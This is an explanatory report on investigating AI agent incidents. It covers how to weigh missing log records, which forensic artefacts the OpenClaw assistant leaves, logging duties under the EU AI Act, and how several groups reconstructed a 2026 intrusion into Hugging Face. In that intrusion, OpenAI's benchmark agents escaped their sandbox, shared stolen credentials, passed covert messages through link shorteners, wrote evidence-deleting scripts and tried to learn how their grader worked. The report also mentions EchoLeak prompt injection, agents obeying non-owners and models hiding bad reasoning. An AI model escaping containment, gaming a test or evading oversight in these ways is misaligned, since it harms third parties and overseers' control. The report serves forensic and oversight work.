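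Examiners use judgement to assign the levels, so they may differ. In his slides, Casey advises people to copy the scale's wording exactly, yet Vanini and colleagues use half levels that aren't in his table. They also raise the file's level for a correct clock to C4 after finding no time anomalies. This is reasonable if Windows would have logged a clock change and the log was complete. Otherwise, finding no anomalies adds little evidence that the clock was correct.

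An article in Communications of the ACM describes a British standard that combines a verbal scale with orders of magnitude. Such scales commonly use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Casey considers numbers more precise but says judges and other non-specialists understand words better. Whether the ratio is given in words or numbers, it is easy to mistake it for the odds that a hypothesis is true. Evidence that is 100 times more likely with a slow clock does not make it 100 times more likely that the clock was slow, because that also depends on how common slow clocks are.

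### Reasoning from a missing record

Casey's slides include an example, adapted from guidance by the British forensic regulator, of a report that states "There were no communications between Mr X and Mr Z." The examiner knows only that their procedures didn't find any. The two men may never have communicated, the messages may have been lost by accident, or somebody may have deleted them.

Under Heinzl and Nissl's approach, a program in the same position would report that the question is undetermined unless it can assume that its records for the period are complete.

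The likelihood ratio shows how much a missing record is worth. Let p be the probability that the event, if it happened, would have left a record that the investigator would have found. If the event didn't happen, the record is certain to be missing, ignoring false records. If it did happen, the probability of a missing record is 1 − p. So:

strength of the missing record as evidence against the event = 1 / (1 − p)

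How strongly a missing record suggests that an agent did not take an action depends on p, the probability that the action would have been recorded if it had happened. If p is 0.99, the record is 100 times more likely to be missing if the action didn't happen than if it did, which is strong evidence that it didn't. If p is 0.5, the ratio is only 2, and if p is 0.1, it is about 1.1, which is almost no evidence.

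For p to be high, the system must have made the record, the record must have survived, and the investigator must have collected and read it correctly. If each of these three steps independently has a 90% chance of success, p is about 0.73 and the ratio is only 3.7. Even when a log seems fairly reliable at every stage, a missing record can therefore be quite weak evidence that nothing happened.

This inference would have failed in one case in Vanini and colleagues' experiment. On the machine with the correct clock, they ran the Google search at 10:45 but later found no cached pages from it. The cache contained nothing from before 11:35, possibly because they had restarted the machine at about that time. An examiner who looked only in the cache might have concluded that nobody had made the search, although Chrome's history still contained it.

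Checking the earliest and latest entries in each source would have revealed that problem. Sequence numbers can reveal gaps in the middle. If a log numbers its entries consecutively and skips from 4102 to 4105, two entries are probably missing. The numbers don't show what they contained, or whether a fault or a person removed them.

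## What an AI agent run leaves behind, and what must be kept

An AI agent's activity can leave records in three places. The harness writes its own files, the machine it runs on (the host) logs programs and connections as it would for any other software, and outside services log the requests they receive. A reviewer needs to know what wrote each record and whether the agent could have changed it afterwards.

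For an agent that can run shell commands, the usual position is roughly this:

| Who writes it | Record | What it contains | Can the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Transcript and session files | Messages, reasoning text if kept, tool calls and results | Often, if its commands run under the account that owns the files |
| Harness | Scheduled jobs and their run history | Tasks for later, and when each one ran | It can usually create jobs, and can often edit the history |
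| Harness | Memory files | Facts and preferences saved for later sessions | Yes, because it writes many of them itself |
| Host | Process, file and network logs | Programs started, files changed, addresses contacted | Usually only with administrator rights |
| Outside service | Audit log | Requests, with the account, the time and often the network address | Usually not, unless its account can manage logging |
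| Outside service | Code history | Each saved change, with an author and a date | In part: it can choose the author name and date, and can sometimes rewrite the history |

The records most useful for explaining a run are often the easiest for the agent to alter. Running the agent in a sandbox can reduce this problem if the harness keeps its files outside the sandbox. Copying each entry to another machine as the harness writes it, as security teams do with ordinary logs, can also help. Investigators have found false entries in real transcripts, so a reviewer shouldn't assume a transcript is reliable just because a program produced it.

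### How Gruber and Hilgert studied OpenClaw

Gruber and Hilgert give the most detailed inventory of one agent's files, in what they describe as the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant. The assistant, OpenClaw, runs on its owner's machine or a rented server. The owner messages it through services such as Telegram or WhatsApp, and it can send email, control a browser, manage a calendar and run commands.

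The researchers first read OpenClaw's source code to see where it was likely to store data. They set up a virtual machine with Debian Linux and took a disk image before installing OpenClaw. After each action, such as installing the agent, sending it a voice message or having it start a second agent, they took another image. Software compared each image with the previous one and listed files that had appeared, disappeared, or changed in name, contents or timestamps. The researchers filtered out the operating system's background activity, opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had done.

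The advantage of this method is that the researchers know the right answer. But their catalogue covers only one version of a program that changes quickly, on one operating system. They examined only the disk, not memory or network traffic, and didn't test how long the traces last.

Nearly everything specific to the agent was in a hidden folder called .openclaw in the user's home directory. It contained:

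- the configuration, with several older copies;
- files that describe the agent's persona, its user and its standing instructions;
- daily memory notes, and a database for searching them;
- a transcript for each session, and an index of sessions;
- definitions of scheduled jobs, and a history of their runs;
- images and voice notes that the user had sent.

The transcripts were the most detailed source. Each tool call has its own identifier, which is repeated in the result, so a reviewer can match the two without relying on timestamps. The result of a shell command may also include how long the command took and its exit code, a number that indicates success or failure.

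Deleting a session in OpenClaw removes it from the index but leaves the transcript on the disk, with the word "deleted" and a time added to the file name.

The program's running logs are much easier to lose. OpenClaw keeps them in a separate temporary folder and deletes log files more than 24 hours old whenever the logging component starts or its settings change. An owner who restarts OpenClaw two days after an incident to see what went wrong could delete the logs of that incident. It is safer to copy the folder before restarting.

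Other agent software may leave far less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert compared their results with Walker and colleagues' 2024 study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for running several agents together. Walker and colleagues recovered no reasoning text or structured log of tool calls, though they hadn't looked for either. AutoGen's developers had by then deprecated its built-in runtime logging. A reviewer of a finished AutoGen run might have to rely mainly on records from the host and outside services.

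### Five phases of an investigation

Gruber and Hilgert divide the examination into five phases. Applied to the overnight run that lost the customer database, they would look roughly like this:

1. Characterise the agent. Which model was it using, which tools did it have, and did its permissions let it delete a database?
2. Reconstruct its knowledge. Which memory notes, instructions and files had the harness given the model before the deletion?
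3. Trace the interaction. Who sent messages to the agent, through which service, and what could that person see of its work?
4. Reconstruct the actions. Which tool calls, scheduled jobs and second agents ran, and when?
5. Attribute them. Which actions go back to a request from the user, and which did the agent start without one?

Reviewers recover evidence in the first four phases and interpret it in the last. This separation is useful because two reviewers can agree that an agent ran a deletion command at 02:14 and still disagree about whether the instruction "clean up unused servers" authorized it.

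The older configuration copies help with the first phase. Suppose the database disappeared on 5 March, and the copies date from 1 March and 9 March. The 1 March copy is the best guide to the agent's permissions when the database disappeared. Comparing the two copies would show whether somebody had reduced those permissions after the loss, in which case the current file would list fewer permissions than the agent probably had on 5 March.

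In the second phase, the transcript can supply old versions of files that have since changed. When the agent reads or writes a memory file with its file tools, the transcript records the contents. A reviewer can put these copies in order to see roughly how the file developed. But if the user edits the file in a text editor, the transcript doesn't record that change.

The third phase covers what the user saw, a question that rarely comes up with ordinary logs. With some models, OpenClaw forwards only the final answer to the user, without the reasoning or tool call details. The transcript on disk can therefore contain a clear warning sign that the user never saw, and it would be unfair to conclude from it that the user knew what the agent was about to do.

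The phase also has to establish who sent the messages. For Telegram, OpenClaw stores the sender's name, handle and numeric identifier with the text. This matters because in laboratory experiments by Shapira and colleagues, which Gruber and Hilgert cite, OpenClaw agents sometimes obeyed people who weren't their owners.

The order of the phases may bias the reviewer, who reads the agent's instructions and conversations before its actions. If two people are available, one could start with the fourth phase and write down the actions before reading anything else.

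### Where OpenClaw's records can mislead

The transcript labels each message with a role, such as "user" or "assistant". An OpenClaw agent can start a second agent, called a subagent, and give it a task. In the subagent's transcript, that task has the label "user", although no human wrote it. A reviewer who opened only this file might report that the user had asked for the databases to be deleted, when the request came from the main agent.

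The parent's transcript links it to the subagent. It contains the tool call that started the subagent, the task text and the new session's identifier. The session index may also name the parent. A third record, a list of subagent runs, is less dependable because OpenClaw may remove entries as soon as the subagent finishes, or by default about an hour after creating them. The subagent's own transcript often stays on disk after its index entry is gone, so searching the folder can find sessions that the index doesn't list.

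Actions from scheduled jobs may not appear in the main transcript. OpenClaw can run a job in the main session or in a separate one. If the job runs in a separate session, a reviewer who reads the whole main transcript could find no trace of it, even if it ran at 03:00 every night. The job definitions and run history provide the missing information. They also help reviewers identify actions that the agent took without a user message just before them, although the user may have asked for the schedule weeks earlier.

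A tool call can also appear in one record and be missing from another. OpenClaw's running logs record the start and end of each tool call under the same identifier that the transcript uses. If a call is in the logs but not in the transcript, somebody may have edited the transcript, though the gap could also have an innocent cause, such as a crash before the harness saved the call. Gruber and Hilgert have published a program that merges the logs, transcripts and configuration changes into one timeline and looks for such discrepancies. The logs last only about a day, so a reviewer can make this check only if they arrive quickly or have a copy of the logs.

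The exact text that the model received before a decision is the hardest thing to recover. OpenClaw builds it from the conversation, memory notes, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools, and doesn't store the result. In a long session, it also replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. The transcript marks where this happened. If the user wrote "never touch the customer database" before such a point, the reviewer can't assume that the model still received the instruction afterwards, and should check whether the summary includes it.

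The same request can also leave different traces. When the researchers asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. They couldn't get identical runs even when they held constant every setting they could. This weakens a technique that works well on Windows, which is to recognise an action by the known group of artefacts it leaves, as in Carvey's experiments with USB devices. On an OpenClaw machine, the absence of a scheduled job is poor evidence that nobody asked for a reminder. File locations and formats did stay the same between runs, so a reviewer still knows where to look.

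### Reasoning text is a statement by the actor

Reasoning text is most like something a person involved in an incident wrote down at the time. An investigator would read a suspect's diary because it might reveal a motive, an accomplice or the location of a document, and would then look for the document. But the investigator wouldn't accept the suspect's explanation of their actions just because it was in the diary.

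What a reviewer can do with the text depends on the kind of claim it contains. Suppose an agent's reasoning before the deletion reads, in part, "The list shows that db-old has no connections, so it is unused and I can remove it." (This is an invented example.) It contains three claims:

- The agent had seen a list with no connections for db-old. The reviewer can check this in the earlier tool results.
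- The agent was going to remove db-old. The next tool call will confirm or contradict this.
- It removed db-old *because* the list showed no connections. Nothing in the transcript can confirm this by itself.

If the first claim is false, that is a valuable finding, because it may mean the model misread the list or produced a result that no tool had returned. The third claim is a hypothesis about cause. The agent might have removed the server anyway because its instructions stressed saving money.

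The third kind of claim calls for caution. Gruber and Hilgert cite evaluations by model providers and independent researchers in which reasoning models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. Ezell and colleagues cite research by Baker and colleagues showing that strongly penalising a model in training for reasoning about how to cheat can lead it to hide the bad behaviour rather than stop. If a model was trained this way, a reasoning record with no sign of bad behaviour would be weak evidence that there was none.

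Some providers release summaries instead of the full reasoning, and these can still be a good source of leads. Gruber and Hilgert found Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries comprehensive and informative, but couldn't compare them with the full reasoning because they had no access to it. Providers may also send an encrypted version of the reasoning, which an investigator can't read.

When an agent's reasoning is missing, some software generates likely reasoning from the agent's inputs and outputs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes one such system, Watson. Watson's output is a later inference by another model, so a reviewer should never file it with reasoning the agent produced during the run.

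To test a suspected cause, a reviewer has to change it and see whether the result changes. Wang and colleagues' DoVer method does this by editing a suspected message, instruction or plan and rerunning the rest of the task. Because agents vary between runs, a single repeat would prove little. If the agent deleted db-old in 18 of 20 repeats with the original instruction but in only 2 of 20 with a clearer one, that would be strong evidence that the unclear wording makes the deletion more likely. It would also support the same explanation for the original run, without proving it, provided the reviewer had recreated the original conditions closely enough. The repeats are only safe on a copy of the system, since 20 of these 40 runs would delete db-old.

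### Two deletions that match no tool call

In this invented case, a company's agent works in a container and has an account with an outside storage service. The service's audit log records two deletions by that account at 14:05:00. The agent's transcript has no tool call that deletes anything and no entry stamped 14:05:00. The obvious worry is that somebody else has the agent's password.

The reviewer first compares the clocks. The container's log includes a request to the storage service at 14:00:35. The service recorded that request, with the same request number, at 14:02:10. If the service's clock is right, the container's clock is 95 seconds slow, and the reviewer has to add 95 seconds to every time from the container. The harness also runs in the container, so the times in the transcript need the same correction.

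| Recorded time | Whose clock | Corrected time | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:35 | Container | 14:02:10 | The container sends a request to the storage service |
| 14:02:10 | Storage service | 14:02:10 | The same request arrives |
| 14:02:40 | Container | 14:04:15 | Transcript: the agent starts a script in the background |
| 14:03:25 | Container | 14:05:00 | Container log: the script contacts the storage service |
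| 14:05:00 | Storage service | 14:05:00 | Two deletions under the agent's account |

Before the correction, the script's activity seemed to come 95 seconds before the deletions, and nothing in the container coincided with them. With the correction, the script's contact with the service falls in the same second as the deletions, 45 seconds after the agent started the script. The agent's own script then replaces an unknown person using the account as the best explanation for the deletions.

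This also explains why the transcript has no record of the deletion. The harness recorded the tool call that started the script. Because the script ran in the background, the call returned at once, probably reporting success. The harness was not involved in what the script did 45 seconds later.

A time match alone wouldn't exclude a stolen password, so the reviewer should also read the script to see whether it names the two deleted items. The audit log may include the network address the deletions came from, which should be the container's. The reviewer also needs a second matching request from after 14:05, because they can't tell from one pair of times whether the clock jumped in between. The 95 seconds also include the request's travel time, so the true offset may be slightly smaller. That hardly matters here, but it would if several scripts had been active within the same second.

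Even if all these checks succeed, they establish only that the agent's script deleted the items. The clocks are irrelevant to whether the user had asked for the deletion.

The result depends on three records from different sources. If the company had destroyed the container when the run ended, as many do, the script's log would have been lost too. The reviewer might still suspect the script from the transcript and the audit log, but couldn't show that it contacted the storage service at 14:05:00.

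### What investigators need somebody to have kept

Ezell and colleagues sort the information investigators need into three groups. The first is activity logs, which record the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, including filters and the code that passes messages between components. Each entry should have a timestamp and identifiers for the user, session and component.

The second group is documentation of the system. An investigator needs a record of the exact versions of the model and the harness, and a log of what the developer changed between versions. To rerun an incident, the investigator also needs the settings that control randomness and may need access to the same model. Developers routinely retire old models, and a version record is of limited use for a rerun if nobody can still run that model.

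The third group of information covers the tools, including what each one allowed the agent to do, any errors it returned, how the agent got access to it, and its state before and after use. For example, a shopping agent's log might contain a click on "buy", but the investigator also needs to know what was in the basket. Access matters because the agent may have used the user's password, the developer's, or an account it created for itself.

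Their case study shows what happens without these records. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, that researchers found and Microsoft then fixed. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data, even if the user did nothing. An outsider can tell from the public notices that the filters failed, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognised it as untrusted and complied anyway. These failures would probably need different fixes, and only the logs and reasoning text could help tell them apart.

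Complete logs are also a serious privacy risk, since they contain whatever people told the agent and whatever it read in their mail. Ezell and colleagues therefore propose that incident reports contain redacted logs, or only the parts that aren't sensitive. The developer would keep the full logs, with anonymised user identifiers, and give them to investigators who asked for them when the case warranted it.

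One proposal is that developers store complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation begins. They would keep logs longer from the start where incidents are more likely or would be worse, for example when an agent gives financial advice or can buy things with a user's account.

As a model for the default period, they point to Anthropic's practice as of May 2025 of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. Thirty days is enough for a loss that is noticed quickly, such as a database that disappears overnight, but much too short for a slow theft. In 2023, Microsoft couldn't rule out that the email intrusion had started earlier than its records showed, because of its own 30-day limit. The two-year extension doesn't solve this, because nobody extends a log's retention before they know something has happened.

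Some business customers also have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a full investigation impossible, but suggest that strict rules on who qualifies for these agreements could at least reduce some kinds of misuse. These customers can still keep their own transcripts, and probably should if their agents have access to anything valuable.

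These proposals appeared in 2025 and at the time depended on developers adopting them voluntarily. The paper doesn't test how often the listed records would have been enough to explain an incident.

### What agent logging tools actually record

The survey by Wang and colleagues covers research published between 2024 and August 2026. It leaves out closed commercial products, so it is a good guide to what researchers have built but a weaker one to what companies run. It cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% said they had a mature way of governing them.

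Most of the logging systems reviewed record individual model and tool calls, with their inputs, results and timings, and link each call to its run. Fewer record the agent's reasoning or its permissions at the time of an action. Missing permission records are a serious problem for an investigator. If an agent deletes a database, the person responsible may be whoever gave it permission, and an ordinary log of the call doesn't identify that person.

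Records of messages between agents are also weak. A record of what each of two agents did isn't enough to show that one handed the task to the other, so the log has to include the handoff too. The messages can also be evidence themselves. The survey describes AgentLeak, a study that found private information could leak through messages between agents even when the final output contained none of it. A company that keeps only final outputs would miss such a leak.

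Most systems collect their data from inside the harness. This data includes a lot of context, such as which task a tool call belonged to, but it can miss what a script does after it starts. Fewer systems collect data from outside. AgentSight, for example, monitors encrypted traffic to the model and system activity on a Linux machine without changing the agent. Another system puts a gateway between agents and outside services and records each request that passes through.

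A monitor of this sort would probably have caught the background script in the container. But it only detects that a process deleted something, so the agent and task behind the deletion have to be inferred. Only a few of the systems reviewed combine both approaches. The combination is useful to a reviewer because each approach covers much of what the other misses, and an outside monitor is also harder for the agent to tamper with.

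Converting logs from several harnesses into one format is only a partial solution, because two records can have the same type in the common format and still mean different things, as Wang and colleagues warn. For example, OpenClaw's "user" label marks a message from another agent when it appears in a subagent's transcript. A converter that mapped this label to a field called "human request" would replace an ambiguous label, which a reviewer could still resolve, with a wrong one.

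Researchers disagree about how much to keep. Ezell and colleagues want developers to store complete records by default. Wang and colleagues note that evidence omitted during a run can't be faithfully recovered afterwards, but they propose looking for the smallest set of records that is sufficient for a given purpose. Their experiments would remove one type of record at a time and measure how much worse the analysis becomes.

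Such experiments would be useful, and would cost little compared with storing everything for years. But the records needed depend on the question. The identifiers, times and arguments of tool calls may be enough to establish which agent deleted a file, but to discover that a web page contained hidden instructions, the investigator needs the page as the agent received it. Until there are better results, a sensible policy might be to keep everything for a few months and a smaller set, including the tool calls, permissions and links between sessions, for much longer.

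### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will make some logging compulsory, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, a copy of the current text, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation in use.

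Articles 19 and 26 of the Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, require providers and deployers respectively to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Providers are the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers are the organisations that use it. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates.

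These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a few days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the new dates apply to most of the Act's obligations for high-risk systems. There are two of them, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out:

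| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education, biometrics, migration and access to essential services (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Many agents will fall outside both groups. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk because of its use in employment. One that cleans up cloud servers probably wouldn't, even though it could delete a company's customer database.

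Article 12 is also quite general about what to record. It sets detailed minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act states the purposes of logging but not which fields to record. It doesn't mention tool calls, reasoning text or messages between agents.

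*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on the website of the machine learning conference ICML, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors won't satisfy Article 12 where people and AI systems work together. According to the paper, many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, which these logs don't capture. The argument is convincing as advice to anyone who may have to investigate. If a recruiter approved 200 rejections in a minute, the investigator needs a record of the approvals as well as the agent's scores. The paper's reading of the law is more open to dispute, because Article 12 refers only to relevant events and regulators haven't yet had to enforce it.

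Limiting the duty to logs "under their control" could also leave gaps. Suppose a company rents a recruitment agent that runs on the company's own server and sends its email through a third firm. The developer may have only the requests to the model, while the company has the transcripts. The email firm is neither provider nor deployer of the agent, so the Act doesn't oblige it to keep the audit log that would show which applicants received a rejection.

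## What separate investigations recovered from the 2026 agent intrusions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. As with the rented recruitment agent, several organisations each held part of the record. At least six groups have reconstructed some of the intrusion from different evidence, and their early accounts were wrong or unclear on basic points, such as how many agents took part.

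### The July intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, with no outside connection except to Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI gives roughly this order of events:

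- 8 July: Agents get onto the public internet through a flaw in Artifactory. They also use Artifactory to leave one another messages.
- 10 July: One agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shares them with the others.
- 11 July: Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's systems for the first time.
- 12 July: Less than 13 hours after that first command, they have administrator-level access to several groups of servers.
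- 13 July: An agent drafts a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but the change never reaches its products.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of the worker systems that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym.

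### What each group had to work with

Hugging Face had the logs of its own systems and, by luck, some of the agents' logs. The agents had taken control of an unsecured code sandbox outside both companies and used it as their base, and Hugging Face retrieved these logs from there while forcing the agents out. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of the resulting timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

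The two sets of logs are much more useful together because the sandbox logs show the commands the agents issued and the platform logs show what arrived at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, puts the total at 17,613 actions. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to the same number, including 7,677 on 11 July.

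OpenAI had records of its own test runs and of Artifactory, and it traced related behaviour back to 8 May. Chaos Labs' *The swarm that wasn't supposed to exist*, a summary of a talk that OpenAI gave in August, reports that OpenAI reviewed seven billion logs. OpenAI also had files that its agents had stored in a stranger's account on an outside service, which its report calls Organization 1.

OpenAI then gave the research organisations METR and Redwood Research access to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt give the official scope as 26 June to 13 July in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but almost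 every transcript they reviewed dates from 7 July or later. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but it drew on their work. The two reports also depend on OpenAI's records, so they would hardly count as independent sources on Casey's scale.

Outside investigators had only what the agents had left in public. The security company HiddenLayer found two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents had stored tools and stolen files while it was monitoring for threats. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) catalogues 544 objects, and the company retrieved 510 of them. Their upload times span eight hours and 36 minutes, about 8% of the period that Hugging Face's timeline covers. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI Huggingface attack* describes how another group worked from a public repository that had automatically captured some of the agents' code.

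The largest public collection of recovered material began by accident, when three members of a start-up called Parse learned on 11 September that OpenAI agents had tried to use its product in June. They searched services that scan web links and found shortened links that each held a fragment of encoded text and led to the next. One set of fragments, joined together, formed a script for scanning Hugging Face's internal network. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, explains how the three and several colleagues then collected the links from the period of the attack and decoded over 80,000 payloads, the pieces of code or data that the links carried.

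| Source | Period covered | What it can show | What it can't show by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | Commands that the agents issued, and what they did to Hugging Face's systems | How many agents there were, or what they did inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI | May to July | Which models and test runs took part, and how they reached the internet | The full effects on Hugging Face |
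| Wijk and colleagues | Mostly 7 to 13 July | What the agents wrote to each other and reasoned before acting | Activity missing from the records that OpenAI supplied |
| HiddenLayer | Under nine hours on 11 and 12 July | Tools and stolen files that the agents stored in two places | How they first got in, and what many encrypted files contain |
| Swarm traces | Links from the period of the attack | Scripts that the agents wrote | Whether a script ran or worked |

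### Dates that seem to disagree

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the start of the attack to 9 July, the first day in Hugging Face's timeline. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11 July. Most likely, the first two days of Hugging Face's timeline mainly cover preparation in the outside sandbox, whose logs Hugging Face had recovered. If so, a reader who took the timeline's first row as the break-in would date it two days too early.

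Time zones could cause similar confusion, but comparing the two accounts provides a check. HiddenLayer's files show the agents exploiting an internal access tool before 01:38 UTC on 12 July. OpenAI places what looks like the same step shortly before midnight on 11 July. The accounts are consistent if OpenAI's times are in UTC. If they were in California time, midnight would be 07:00 UTC, more than five hours after HiddenLayer's last file.

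Published accounts also changed while the investigations continued, so the first version of each post would have left a reader with the wrong victim and an unnamed entry point. Forlini reports that Hugging Face quietly edited its timeline on 29 July to make clear that Modal, the company whose platform hosted the outside sandbox, had not been hacked. A Modal customer had left an access point open. Hugging Face's account also hadn't named Artifactory as the entry point, which OpenAI did in an update.

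### From one agent to about 700

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an "autonomous agent framework" running on an unknown model. It mentioned a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, but the timeline of 27 July referred to "the agent" in the singular.

HiddenLayer also described a single agent and found its habits puzzling. The agent wrote the same login procedure at least three times instead of reusing it. It used one exploit on six copies of the same program within six minutes and got the same result each time. It guessed file names one by one when it could have listed the directory. HiddenLayer concluded that the actor was immensely capable but had a limited memory and no coherent strategy. HiddenLayer listed several model instances running in parallel as one possible explanation, but said it couldn't settle the question from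 its files.

On 26 August, Wijk and colleagues reported that about 1,200 agents had used the message board in Artifactory and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents had names, assigned one another tasks and shared what they found. Parallel instances are therefore the best explanation for much of the repetition, although some agents may also have been forgetful.

The outsiders' mistake is understandable because the agents' commands could look like the work of one intruder. The agents used the same outside sandbox and the same stolen credentials. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when twenty agents share the account "cloud-cleanup". The messages that would have distinguished the agents were on a server inside OpenAI.

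"700 agents hacked Hugging Face" is a fair summary of a joint effort, but it doesn't mean that each agent got in. Wijk and colleagues counted agents that took part in the attack, and taking part could involve much less than breaking in. OpenAI attributes the main confirmed chain of compromise to an instance of one internal research model. It says the agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale in a more restricted form, played smaller roles. One of them, for example, repeated an earlier exploit on a different worker.

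OpenAI's account of which models were involved also changed. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) blamed "a combination of OpenAI models", including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Forlini pointed out that "including" could mean there were others, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told Fortune that the company had named only two. The August report attributes the Hugging Face intrusion to two models and says a third attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, in a separate test run.

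No later finding seems to have replaced the estimate. In November, ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish article on a talk by Hugging Face founder Thomas Wolf, still put the number at up to 700 agents. Wolf said the security team first noticed many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, and quickly saw that this was no ordinary human attack. He also said that no critical information had been stolen. Given the private code and production credentials in OpenAI's account, that claim holds only if "critical" has a narrow meaning.

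### What the agents wanted

Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to cheat on the benchmark by stealing its solutions. OpenAI gave the same motive on 21 July. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning and messages, reached a different conclusion.

Many of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag, a piece of secret data that proves a task complete. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and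 passed.

Some of HiddenLayer's evidence fits this explanation better than the original one. One recovered tool searched Hugging Face's servers for the name of the group that publishes the benchmark's grading service. Another file contained feedback from a verifier in an earlier evaluation. HiddenLayer read these as signs of an agent looking for solutions, which was reasonable before anyone outside OpenAI had seen the messages.

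Files alone were unlikely to reveal the motive. HiddenLayer found nothing in the tools that distinguished them from those of an intruder with much broader aims. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI Huggingface attack* also describes its conclusions about motivation and attribution as more subjective than the rest.

The reasoning text also has a weakness, because it is the agents' own account. Still, a stated plan is more convincing when many agents discuss it with one another before acting and then carry it out. Wijk and colleagues' explanation is probably the best available, and in both versions the agents were trying to pass a test.

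### Attempts and effects

A recovered script shows what an agent wrote, but it may never have run, or it may have run and failed. Swarm traces describes its payloads as scripts that agents "tried to run", so the list of the agents' exploits that follows may include some that didn't work.

Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched ones from its own investigation and said they duplicated material it already had. This is good evidence that the payloads are genuine, but it doesn't establish that each one succeeded. Hugging Face also said it hadn't known about this list of links, although it knew that the agents had used link shorteners. The links had stayed public for more than two months, and some contained credentials, which Hugging Face had revoked by then.

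To show that a script worked, an investigator needs its output or a record from the system it affected. The scripts indicate that the agents searched Hugging Face's Slack, its internal messaging system, for information about their evaluation. OpenAI's report had already listed Hugging Face's messaging platform among the systems the agents accessed, so the scripts and OpenAI's records support each other. Swarm traces is therefore wrong to say that nobody had ever disclosed any of its details. Swarm traces reports only attempts by the agents to use other language models through Hugging Face.

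Command logs can mislead in the same way. Hugging Face found that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who worked on its timeline, told Forlini that the agents sent every destructive cloud command with DryRun switched on, a setting for simulating an action without carrying it out. An investigator who counted the deletion commands in the log could report destruction that never happened.

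Swarm traces decoded over 80,000 payloads, and Hugging Face listed about 17,600 actions. These totals count different things, so the difference doesn't mean that Hugging Face missed more than 60,000 actions. A payload may be one of many copies, a file of data or a script that nobody ran, and one script can perform several actions. The two records may well overlap a lot.

Even so, Hugging Face's total is best read as a minimum, because it includes only the actions the company could recover, and Swarm traces found scripts meant to delete evidence. HiddenLayer's files contain no trace of how the agents first got into Hugging Face. HiddenLayer warns that this doesn't mean the published account of their entry is wrong, since other activity went through places it couldn't see.

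### How OpenAI discovered that the intruder was its own

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI had the records of the agents' test runs and Hugging Face had the records of the break-in, but neither company yet knew that the two sets of records were related.

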